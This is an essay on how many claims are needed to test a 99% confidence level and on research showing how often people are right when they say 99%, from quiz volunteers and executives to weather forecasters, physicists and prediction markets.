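A forecaster whose true hit rate is exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 claims without a miss, so she will usually fail the test even though her claim is accurate. Someone whose true rate is 99.9% passes 74% of the time. To have a good chance of proving a 99% hit rate with a record of this length, a forecaster needs a true rate considerably higher than 99%. Failing the test doesn't show that the rate is below 99%, and many honest forecasters have records too short to show whether their rate reaches 99% or falls below it.

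The usual error bar fails when every claim in the record is correct. It comes from a normal approximation and is proportional to √(h(1 − h)/n), where h is the observed hit rate and n is the number of claims. When h is 100%, the error bar is zero, so even ten correct claims out of ten would appear to prove infallibility. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, warns against using this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

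A Bayesian would start from a belief about the hit rate and update it on the record, but when the record is short, the result depends heavily on the starting belief. If you begin by treating every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, you need 98 correct claims in a row before you should give the next one 99%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point that is also supposed to be neutral, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and with it you need only 49. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) points out this kind of conflict and recommends using whatever real information is available instead. For a person who says "99%", that information includes how often other people have been right when they said it.

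### Claims that depend on the same event

All these numbers assume independent claims. On the morning of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 72% chance and The Huffington Post 98%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Suppose a forecaster made 100 claims that morning about the next president's party, cabinet and judges, each at 99%, and all would be right if Clinton won and wrong if she lost. If 99% was the right probability, the forecaster had a 99% chance of a perfect record and a 1% chance of 100 misses. The expected number of misses is still one, but the record provides no more evidence about calibration than a single claim would. If Clinton's chance was really 72%, the forecaster was very overconfident but still had a 72% chance of a perfect record.

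Dependence is usually only partial. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the simple case in which a forecaster calls N local contests in each of T elections and any two calls in the same election have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of a single call, the variance of the measured accuracy is

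σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding more contests shrinks the first term but does not change the second. Under the formula, N contests in one election are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 50 states are equivalent to 4.6 independent claims, and 3,000 counties to just under five. A forecaster who made claims about all 50 states would need about 65 elections, or 260 years, to reach the equivalent of 299 independent claims.

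Grimmer and his co-authors calculated similarly long waits. A forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of beating someone who guesses by tossing a coin. Using state results shortens the wait. In simulations where one forecaster knew the true probabilities, it took 14 to 22 elections to tell that forecaster apart from four rivals by their Brier scores on the states. Even these figures are optimistic, because the simulations assume that the conditions of an election never change.

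Tests of language models have the same weakness when several questions are about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the error bar according to how closely the scores within a passage agree. If the scores within each passage always agree, each passage counts as one observation.

When the outcomes of questions depend on one another, a forecaster can also improve her chance of ranking first by gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a set of questions about US politics in 2025, put to a forecaster in 2023 who thinks either party equally likely to win the 2024 election. She could pick a winner and answer every question as if that party had already won. Half the time she would do extremely well, so she would have a much better chance of ranking first than an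 honest forecaster. Bosse and colleagues accordingly list independent outcomes among the qualities of a good question set. They checked that their own 1,499 questions were about different things, which is a weaker condition than independence. The set has 121 questions about diplomacy over the Gaza war, and two quite different ones could still depend on the same ceasefire.

### Errors in judging outcomes

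Suppose the scorer gets 1% of the outcomes backwards. A true 99% record then has an apparent hit rate of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%, with nearly twice as many misses as it really has. A true 99.9% record appears as 98.9%, and a perfect one as 99%. Adding more claims cannot establish a hit rate above 99% unless someone finds the scoring errors.

Real error rates can be higher than 1%. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of the outcomes their AI system determined, four were wrong. Two were reversed, and the other two belonged to questions that should have been thrown out. The team estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a range from 1.6% to 9.8%. If all the errors were reversals, a true 99% record would appear as 94% at the central estimate, and as 89% to 97% across the range.

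Rechecking only the apparent misses would correct most of the scoring errors that affect a 99% forecaster. If 1% of her claims are false and 1% of all claims are scored wrongly, nearly all the errors turn true claims into apparent misses, and only one claim in 10,000 is false but scored as true. Rechecking the misses would therefore raise her measured hit rate from 98.02% to 99.01%. For claims at 60%, the same shortcut would overstate the forecaster's hit rate, because false claims are common there and nobody would recheck the ones scored as true.

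In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used much the same shortcut on 15 established tests of language models. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model was marked wrong on. One flawed arithmetic problem said you had 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags you had, and the official answer was 2. On four of the tests, the share of flawed questions was larger than the reported error rate of leading models at the time. Models still made real mistakes after the clean-up, although people had often blamed the last few errors on such flaws. On most of the tests, no model answered every corrected question correctly.

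Wrong answers can also go uncorrected for years. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the official answer. A language model judged that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong official answer or no single right one, compared with 3% of the rest. Even a 3% error rate would be too high for testing a 99% claim. Some of the errors came from older tests whose answers later tests had copied unchanged. One model agreed with 78% of the wrong official answers, against 38% for similar models, which may mean that the answers were in its training data. A perfect score on a flawed test can suggest the same problem.

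### Which claims to pool

We can get a larger sample by pooling claims at different confidence levels and adding up the expected misses. For example, 100 claims at 98%, 200 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9% should produce 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 misses. But the total can match the expected number even when the forecaster is poorly calibrated on some kinds of claim, as in the earlier example of simple sums and guesses about history. Weather forecasts can likewise be well calibrated overall but overconfident about extreme events, so *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) checks separately whether extremes occur as often as forecast.

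Regulators therefore test each trading desk as well as the whole bank. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk must stop using its own model to set its capital if it has more than 12 misses at 99% in a year. The limit is lenient. By the Committee's binomial figures, a desk whose model is right only 97% of the time would stay within it in 96% of years, and one whose model is right 95% of the time would do so in about half. So the limit mainly catches large failures, which do occur. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested the values that outcomes should fall below only 1% of the time, and for two of the models the error was more than ten percentage points.

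Splitting a record into groups requires more claims, because each group needs its own 299 claims without a miss. It also creates false alarms. If a forecaster with a true hit rate of 99% makes 50 independent claims in each of 20 subjects, there is a 24% chance that at least one subject will have three or more misses and look like a weak spot. Which statements count as equally confident is partly a philosophical question, but the safest course is to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, by subject or by the method behind the claims, and to test any suspicious group again on new claims.

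### How much confidence one person's record can support

Someone who makes one independent 99% claim a day, and is never wrong, can rule out a hit rate below 99% after about ten months. At one claim a week, this takes nearly six years. With a perfect daily record, it would take eight years to support 99.9% and 82 years to support 99.99%. One person can therefore build a record that supports 99%, but can do the same for 99.9% only in repetitive work with quick feedback and scoring errors much rarer than one in a thousand.

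In the online essay *Infinite Certainty* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could reach 99.99% confidence even for "53 is a prime number". Testing such a claim seems to require 10,000 statements, each reached in a new way, because one bad habit of mental arithmetic could affect thousands of claims about primes. de Blanc (2008), in a post also called *Infinite Certainty*, describes asking a friend to promise to pay $100 if a number proved not to be prime. The friend accepted 13 numbers, starting with 7, and the thirteenth was 51, which is 3 × 17. He stood to gain nothing, so accepting made sense only if he was practically certain each time. The chance of a miss within 13 numbers would be about 1 in 770 at a hit rate of 99.99% and 12% at a hit rate of 99%. His mistake is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and very weak evidence against the lower one, although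 he said he had been awake for a day.

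## How often people are right when they say 99%

One person rarely makes enough 99% claims to test them, but researchers can put the same questions to many people and pool the answers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein did this in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). When their volunteers gave odds of 100 to 1 (just over 99%) that an answer was right, between 13% and 27% of those answers were wrong. Later researchers found that executives, economists and security officials were also right much less often than they claimed, though usually at lower levels of confidence. Weather forecasters and prediction markets do much better.

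### Quiz answers

Fischhoff and his co-authors began by varying the question format, in case overconfidence came from one way of asking. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, illustrates the formats with a question about absinthe. People can complete the sentence "Absinthe is a ..." in their own words and give the probability that they are right. They can read the statement "Absinthe is a precious stone" and give the probability that it is true. Or they can see two answers, and either pick one and rate it from 50% to 100%, or rate one that the researchers have picked, from 0% to 100%. In all the formats, when volunteers said 100%, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time.

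Some of those errors could come from rounding, since a person who is 97% sure may write 100%. Percentages also make strong beliefs hard to distinguish, because odds from 100 to 1 up to a million to 1 all fall between 99% and 100%. So the next three experiments asked for odds, and people could write numbers as large as they liked. Experiment 2 asked which of two causes of death was more common in the United States. Experiment 3 asked the same kind of question after a lecture on probability, odds and calibration, in case people had misunderstood the scale. Experiment 4 used general-knowledge questions.

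| Stated odds | Hit rate if calibrated | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.01% | 73% | 87% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 96% | 94% |

When volunteers gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they made 13 to 27 times as many errors as they should have. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong once in every 10 to 25 answers instead of about once in a million.

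People were right more often when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave odds of 100 to 1, but the difference was far smaller than the stated odds implied. In Experiment 2, they were right 73% of the time at 100 to 1 and 90% of the time at a million to one. Those hit rates correspond to real odds of 2.7 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the real odds rose by a factor of a little over three while the stated odds rose by a factor of 10,000. In the other two experiments, the real odds also rose by a factor of between three and four. Lichtenstein and her co-authors had noticed the same thing in earlier work, where they wrote that people act as though they can make "much finer distinctions in their degree of ..." than they really can.

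The hit rate at 100 to 1 was higher after the lecture, perhaps because some people in Experiment 2 had not understood what such odds mean. Misunderstanding can't fully explain the overconfidence, because people who had heard the lecture still made 13 times as many errors as those odds imply.

To test whether people meant the large odds they wrote, the researchers offered volunteers a bet on all the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The volunteer would pay $1 for each wrong answer. For every answer, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, pay the volunteer $1 if it was red, and put it back. On average, someone who was right 50 times as often as they were wrong would break even, and someone who was right more often than that would make money. Most of those offered the bet accepted it.

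The bet was a bad one for the volunteers. Suppose a volunteer had 40 answers covered by the bet and got 85% of them right. She would pay $6 for her six errors and could expect to collect about 78 cents from the bag. The volunteers' willingness to play suggests that they believed their odds, at least roughly, so the quiz results are hard to dismiss as careless use of a scale. The bet can't show that people who wrote "a million to one" believed that exact figure, because it treated all odds above 50 to 1 alike.

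The choice of questions also affects the result. Lichtenstein and her co-authors warn about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Many people will confidently and wrongly pick Ireland, and a quiz with too many such questions makes people look overconfident. Errors in a pooled record are also not independent, since one misleading question can catch dozens of people. Using many questions helps somewhat, but not if the researchers tend to pick surprising facts. The figures of 73%, 87% and 80% are therefore specific to these questions, and there is no reason to expect the same ones from a doctor or an engineer.

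### Setting a range

People usually do even worse when they have to set a range themselves. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School to estimate quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in 1965, and they published the results in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982). For each quantity, students gave a low figure and a high figure, chosen so that they saw a 1% chance of the true value being below the range and a 1% chance of it being above. These 98% ranges should have missed 2% of the true values, but they missed more than 40%. Other students gave wider ranges, with only a one-in-1,000 chance of a miss at each end. Those ranges also missed about 40% of the true values, although they should have missed one in 500.

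Other researchers soon got similar results. In 1976, Lichtenstein and her co-authors called the bias "nearly universal". Between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%.

People should express the same beliefs whether they judge the probability of a statement or set a range for a quantity. According to the 1976 review, a question about the population of Brazil can always be turned into a statement, such as "the population of Brazil exceeds 85 million". If 85 million is the top of your 98% range, you should give that statement a probability of 1%. In practice, people's answers to the two kinds of question are less consistent than this.

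In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people questions such as when the first hot-air balloon flight took place. People who chose between two possible answers were only slightly overconfident, while those who set ranges were very overconfident. Some of the ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew. If errors follow a normal bell curve, shrinking a well-calibrated 80% range to 40% of its width means it will contain the true value only 39% of the time. For a 99% range, the figure is 70%.

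Overconfidence also depended on how the question was asked. It was worst when Soll and Klayman asked for a single range, lower when they asked for the low and high figures separately, and lower again when they also asked for a middle estimate. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin gave people ready-made ranges and asked how likely each was to contain the true value. These people were much less overconfident than people who had to produce a range themselves.

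There is no single hit rate for human claims of 99%. An engineer who says she is 99% sure that a bridge will cost between $40 million and $50 million is probably more likely to be wrong than one who gives 99% to the statement "the bridge will cost less than $50 million", even if both know the same things. But people can also be overconfident when they judge statements. The volunteers who gave odds of 100 to 1 that their own answers were right were wrong far more than one time in a hundred. Average overconfidence on a quiz can be small even when people's most confident answers are wrong far more often than they claim, because the average also includes the many questions on which people admit to guessing.

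### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Meteorologists began attaching degrees of certainty to forecasts long before psychologists took an interest. Lichtenstein and her co-authors recount that in 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed giving every weather prediction a number to show how likely it was to be right. He tried this with his own forecasts and, by his count, those he had marked as almost certain came true 98.5% of the time.

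"Almost certain" is not a probability, so Cooke's record can't be well or badly calibrated in the strict sense. Some of the forecasts must also have been easy, since it hardly ever rains in Perth in midsummer. Still, very few people who have kept track of predictions they were almost certain about have been right so close to 99% of the time.

American forecasters have given numerical probabilities of rain since the 1960s. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined more than 17,000 such forecasts from Chicago in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), and found that at each forecast probability, the share of forecasts followed by rain was close to that probability. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to use probabilities accurately. It is less informative about 99% forecasts than about 30% forecasts, because the forecasters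 mostly rounded to the nearest ten percentage points.

Weather forecasters can set ranges well too. In an earlier experiment in Denver, Murphy and Winkler asked experienced forecasters for 75% ranges for the next temperature high or low. Of 132 ranges, 73% contained the measured temperature. In a later experiment in Milwaukee, 79% of 432 ranges did. The Denver shortfall could easily be due to chance, and the Milwaukee forecasters were, if anything, slightly too cautious. However, a 75% or 80% range is easier to get right than a 98% one because it depends less on how often rare surprises occur. A forecaster can learn the usual size of her errors in a month and still not know how large the worst error in a hundred will be.

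Expert bridge players were also well calibrated. In bridge, partners bid for the right to play a hand by promising to win a certain number of rounds. Gideon Keren, in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), asked players after the bidding how likely the promise was to be kept. The experts' probabilities closely matched how often promises were kept, while amateurs were overconfident. Players find out within minutes whether the promise was kept, and a serious player plays thousands of hands.

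But bridge players are not well calibrated about everything in bridge. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) asked competitive players to predict their results before each session. The players received their actual results afterwards, knew how good they were compared with the others, and remembered their past performance without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident. Predicting your own result is different from judging a hand of cards, and hope may bias the prediction. In Moore and Healy's terms, the players' error was overestimation rather than overprecision. The study shows that regular feedback does not eliminate every kind of overconfidence, even in people who attend to it.

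### Published measurements

Physicists learn early to report how uncertain their measurements are, so published constants can show how well people judge their own errors when that is part of their job. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff took old measurements, worked out the 98% range implied by each reported uncertainty, and checked whether it contained the modern value, which is precise enough to serve as the truth. Of their 27 measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, three (11%) had ranges that missed the modern value. If the ranges had been accurate and the measurements independent, the chance of three or more misses would have been under 2%.

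An 89% hit rate is far better than the Harvard students managed, but it still means over five times as many misses as there should have been. The measurements were probably not independent, because experimenters knew each other's results. In 1929, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4, and in 1941 he recommended 299,776 with the same margin. The modern value is 299,792, so a dozen years of new experiments had moved the accepted figure away from the truth, leaving it off by about four times the stated margin.

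In *Not Normal* (2017), David Bailey examined a much larger collection, 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. Most of the true values are unknown, so he compared different measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by its reported uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and errors followed the normal curve, differences of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons. In some fields they were up to 100,000 times as common.

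The differences fitted curves with much heavier tails than the normal curve, often close to the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. Under the normal curve, 99% of values fall within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean. If the errors instead followed a Cauchy curve with the reported uncertainty as its scale, the same range would miss 24% of the time. That is an extreme case, and many fields do better. But a scientist whose uncertainty is about right for ordinary errors can still be badly wrong about the rare ones, which determine how wide a 99% range should be.

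These tests have a bias. People remeasure a quantity more often when its measurements disagree, so the best-studied quantities may include a disproportionate number with inconsistent results. Published error bars also don't always reflect how uncertain the physicists were, because some physicists report only the errors they know how to calculate. Readers who convert such an error bar into a 99% range will be overconfident, whatever the physicist believed.

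### Executives, economists and security officials

Corporate executives did worse than the weather forecasters on a similar task. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the coming year, mostly from chief financial officers. Each executive gave a low figure and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the return would be below the low one and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. The actual return fell inside these 80% ranges only 36% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the ranges should have been nearly three times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time.

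The effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because executives who answered in the same quarter were all predicting the same number. The survey also covers only ten years, including the 2008 crash, and a different decade could have given a noticeably different hit rate. But one bad year is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because an accurate 80% range for the stock market has to be wide, and the executives gave narrow ones year after year. Those who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies, where they had more information and different outcomes to predict.

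Professional economic forecasters are overconfident too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to divide 100% among possible ranges for figures such as growth and inflation. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed more than 16,000 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). The forecasters' average confidence was 53%, and they were right 23% of the time. This shows that people can be overconfident even when they claim only slightly better than even odds. It isn't evidence about 99% claims, since few economists would give 99% to a narrow range of growth rates.

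In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman tested nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries, who made more than 60,000 judgements about present facts and near-future events in world affairs. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Friedman chose the statements, so the result does not measure the accuracy of the reports that officials write at work, where they can consult colleagues and intelligence files and can decline to answer.

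For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who analyzed politics and economics for a living to forecast events over many years. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives the results for their most extreme claims. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. These error rates are roughly the same as those of the Oregon volunteers in 1977, even though the experts were answering questions about their own field.

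### A million questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasts from crowds look far better. In October 2026, PNAS published a study by a team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University. According to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew-language report *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (2026), the team analysed 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on four platforms. Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, while Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without trading. The questions covered 12 subjects, including elections, technology and security, with outcomes hours to years away.

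*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract, which calls the forecasts "overall highly calibrated". Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time on each platform and in many of the subjects. There were exceptions in "highly consequential areas". Blizovsky reports that the forecasts were too high for events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events in elections.

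This is strong evidence that, across most of the scale, the platforms are right about as often as their prices imply. Near the ends, "about p%" is too imprecise, because it could describe events that are priced at 99% but happen 98% of the time. The overall result also doesn't show whether the errors by subject extend to the most extreme prices. If they do, a price of 1% for the outbreak of a war is more likely to be too high than too low, and anyone 99% confident of peace is probably slightly too cautious.

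*Makers and Takers* (2025), by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan, analysed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi alone and found a similar pattern. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. A contract pays $1 if the event happens. If a 5-cent contract loses 60% of its cost on average, then ignoring fees it pays out only about 2% of the time, and the opposite outcome, priced at 95%, happens about 98% of the time. Gamblers on horse races also overpay for outsiders. This evidence suggests that favourites on Kalshi win more often than their prices imply, whereas the Oregon volunteers' favourite answers were right much less often than their odds implied.

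Hypermind, a prediction market company, has reported similar accuracy for its own markets. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 resolved markets over 12 years. The probabilities differed from how often the events happened by less than one percentage point on average, when grouped into bins five points wide. The top bin runs from 95% to 100%, which is too wide to test 99% claims separately. The sample is also too small to say much about those claims unless a large share of the markets reached 99%.

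Calibrated forecasts can still lack resolution, so Tabarrok's comment on the PNAS result, "Can't beat that", is a little too generous. The preprint *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the study, emphasises that the forecasts were already calibrated early on, "when information is scarce". But a market can be calibrated a year before an election just by giving both candidates a 50% chance.

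The platforms also differ from the other groups because their prices combine many people's opinions, and those who think a price is wrong can profit by changing it. A well-calibrated market may consist largely of overconfident traders whose errors cancel out, so its record is no reason to trust one trader who says 99%. Many of the million questions must depend on the same events, so the effective sample is smaller than a million.

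### Quick and clear feedback

A common explanation for these differences is that people become calibrated when they learn quickly and clearly whether they were right. The table compares some of the groups on that basis.

| Group | When they learn the outcome | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, Denver | Within about a day | 75% | 73% |
| Weather forecasters, Milwaukee | Within about a day | 75% | 79% |
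| Finance chiefs | After a year | 80% | 36% |
| Professional economic forecasters | After months or years, with later revisions | 53% | 23% |
| Security officials | In daily work, often late or never | 90% | Under 60% |
| Measurers of the speed of light | After years or decades | 98% | 89% |
| Harvard business students | No regular practice | 98% | Under 60% |

The two groups with fast feedback have the smallest gaps, and Keren's bridge experts fit the pattern. The outcomes in those cases are also unambiguous. A thermometer shows whether it is 65 degrees, but an official who warned of a crisis that never came can believe that the warning prevented it.

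Prompt feedback does not explain the physicists' results so well. Their feedback was slower than anyone else's, and sometimes came after their deaths, yet they missed by nine points while the finance chiefs missed by 44. They had other advantages, such as instruments they could test and a habit of calculating errors. Feedback also does not explain the results of the competitive bridge players who mispredicted their own sessions, since they received it promptly and stayed overconfident.

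The groups also differ in more than feedback. In 1976, Lichtenstein and her co-authors wrote that it was unclear whether the weather forecasters' good results came from training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity they forecast. Tomorrow's temperature is easier to bound than next year's stock market. Meteorologists also have computer models, and their outcomes are spread over many separate days, whereas one crash can make every finance chief's forecast wrong at once. People who are bad at a job may leave it, and those who remain would then look well calibrated even if nobody had learned anything. And 75% ranges, 80% ranges and 90% statements are not equally difficult, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide to who is most overconfident.

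The comparison between professions can only suggest that feedback is worth testing. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to randomly give feedback to some people and not others, then compare them on the same questions. A few early studies found that practice helped somewhat.

It also can't show that good calibration on one task carries over to another. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* uses an early 2025 survey in which professional meteorologists estimated how accurate forecasts will be in the future. It justifies relying on them partly by their good calibration, which it credits to computer models and to regular predictions and feedback. But that feedback was about the weather, and the survey also asked how artificial intelligence, funding and staffing will change their profession, which they have had almost no practice predicting.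 On such questions a meteorologist who says 99% may be no more reliable than the finance chiefs, and it will take years to find out.

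## Why human judgement falls short of 99%

Slow feedback may explain why people stay overconfident, but not why they become overconfident. Some psychologists attribute overconfidence to how people search their memories, and others to random error or the questions researchers choose. A few argue that people who give overly narrow ranges are behaving sensibly. Most of these explanations address average overconfidence, and not all of them explain overconfidence near certainty.

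### Neglected reasons against an answer

Suppose a quiz asks whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. You remember a Roman legend about Sabine women, choose Rome, and base your confidence on how good that reason seems. You may not have looked for a reason to choose India. When you look only for reasons that support your choice, you can find some support for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

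In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this idea on volunteers in Oregon. Each person answered ten two-choice questions in the usual way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rated the strength of each. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and the hit rate, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, while the hit rate rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so the exercise may have improved people's answers as well as reducing their confidence in wrong ones.

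In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer made no difference, presumably because people already had one in mind. Writing a reason against it brought stated probabilities significantly closer to hit rates, but average overconfidence fell only from 7.4 points to 5.2, a drop that could be due to chance. People found it hard to argue against their own answers, and 11 of the 66 who had to do so wrote mostly reasons in favour. Those who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly, perhaps because their objections often only qualified the reason in favour.

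The ratings from the first experiment also suggest that people neglect opposing reasons. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but about zero with the strength of the first reason against it.

Asking people to think of objections may also hint that they should write lower numbers. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research project that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked on, describes an experiment that tried to avoid this hint. Researchers gave some people a question with one possible answer and others the same question with two. Adding the second answer reduced overconfidence, although nobody had told these people to doubt themselves. But in another part of the study, asking people for reasons for and against their answers did not help, so the main result of 1980 is less secure than it first looked.

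Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, raise a broader objection. People are often underconfident on easy quizzes, but if they searched for one-sided evidence, they should be overconfident on easy and hard quizzes alike. It is hard to believe that easier questions make people search for reasons against their answers.

### Small samples from memory

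Overconfidence in ranges has a different explanation. Most people asked to give a range for the population of Burma don't know the figure, so they think of a few other Asian countries whose populations they do know and treat the spread of those figures as the spread of all the possibilities. Patrik Hansson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman call this naive sampling. People accurately describe the cases they remember, but forget that a handful of cases rarely includes the extremes.

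Suppose you estimate Burma's size by recalling three other countries, and your range runs from the smallest of the three to the largest. If Burma is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four. It falls outside your range if it ranks first or fourth, so a range that feels certain will be right only half the time. With n remembered countries, the chance of being right is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

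| Remembered cases | Chance that their full range contains the new value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 199 | 99% |

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports the same 50% from a simulation of the process with the populations of 188 countries. Narrower ranges also contain new values less often than they should. If the values follow a normal curve and you recall four of them, the middle half of your sample contains a new value only 34% of the time, instead of 50%. A small sample tends to be less spread out than the full set of values, which lowers the figure from 50% to 39%. The sample is also usually off-centre, which lowers it further to 34%.

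The theory also explains why people do better when someone else supplies the range. To judge whether Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, you can count how many of the countries you remember fall in that range. If a quarter of them do, you say 25%. That estimate is rough but about right on average, however few countries you remember.

To test this, Hansson and colleagues asked 20 students for ranges and another 20 to judge the probability that those same ranges were right. The judges were much less overconfident, but their probabilities were still about ten points too high, while the simulation had predicted almost no error. One possible reason is that both groups thought of the same familiar countries, so the judges found too many of them inside the range. When the judges later produced their own ranges, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

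Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, developed the theory further. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) supported it with four experiments on how people guess a single value. People sometimes guessed a value that they clearly knew, when asked, was among the least likely. This is much easier to explain if they consult a few cases that come to mind than if they consult everything they know.

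If short-term memory limits the sample, people who can hold more in mind should give wider ranges. *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) tested how many digits 49 people could remember and asked them for 80% ranges on 20 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the true value about 30% of the time, and people with better memories did not give reliably wider ones. An earlier laboratory study by Hansson's group had found that people with better short-term memory tended to be less overconfident. That study used invented companies, so nobody had prior knowledge of them. Kaesler and colleagues could not control what people already knew, and 49 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

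### Random error

People can be wrong more than 1% of the time when they claim 99% confidence, even if their judgements are unbiased. Suppose the probability you state is the one your evidence supports, plus a random error that is equally likely to raise or lower it. You might say 99% today about something you would have called 96% yesterday. Many more claims deserve a probability below 99% than above it, so a stated 99% is more often too high than too low.

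The size of the effect is easiest to work out in log-odds. On a quiz with two answers per question, the stated log-odds in favour of whichever answer is printed first average about zero. Suppose that 70% of their variance reflects real differences in the evidence and the other 30% is random error. If both follow a normal curve, the best estimate of what the evidence supports is 0.7 times the stated figure. A claim of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, and 0.7 × 4.6 is about 3.2, or a probability of roughly 96%. Someone with no bias would therefore be wrong on about 4% of her 99% claims, instead of the 1% she states.

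The actual hit rate would be slightly below 96%, because the right probability is higher than 96% for some of these claims and lower for others, and the lower ones reduce the average more than the higher ones raise it. If the stated log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the hit rate is about 95%.

The same person can look underconfident if we group her claims by the probability they deserve. With the same figures, claims that deserve 96% get an average stated probability of about 94%, because on a scale that ends at 100% an error can lower the number much further than it can raise it. *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994), by Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, drew attention to such effects and, according to Juslin and colleagues, prompted much of the later research on how random error distorts calibration studies.

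A stated probability cannot exceed 100%, so any error in an answer of 100% must be an overstatement. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with the size of the random error as its only adjustable number, to almost 40,000 quiz answers from their own laboratory. The model closely matched the calibration curve, including the shortfall at 100%. The best fit implied that people's stated probabilities typically differed from their underlying judgements by about 14 percentage points.

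A good fit does not prove that random error is the only cause. The psychologist Gideon Keren, reviewing the debate in 1997, thought there was enough evidence to reject the view that overconfidence is "entirely a statistical artifact". Random error also matters to people who rely on the estimates, because a patient whose doctor is wrong too often when 99% confident faces the same risk whether the doctor is biased or inconsistent.

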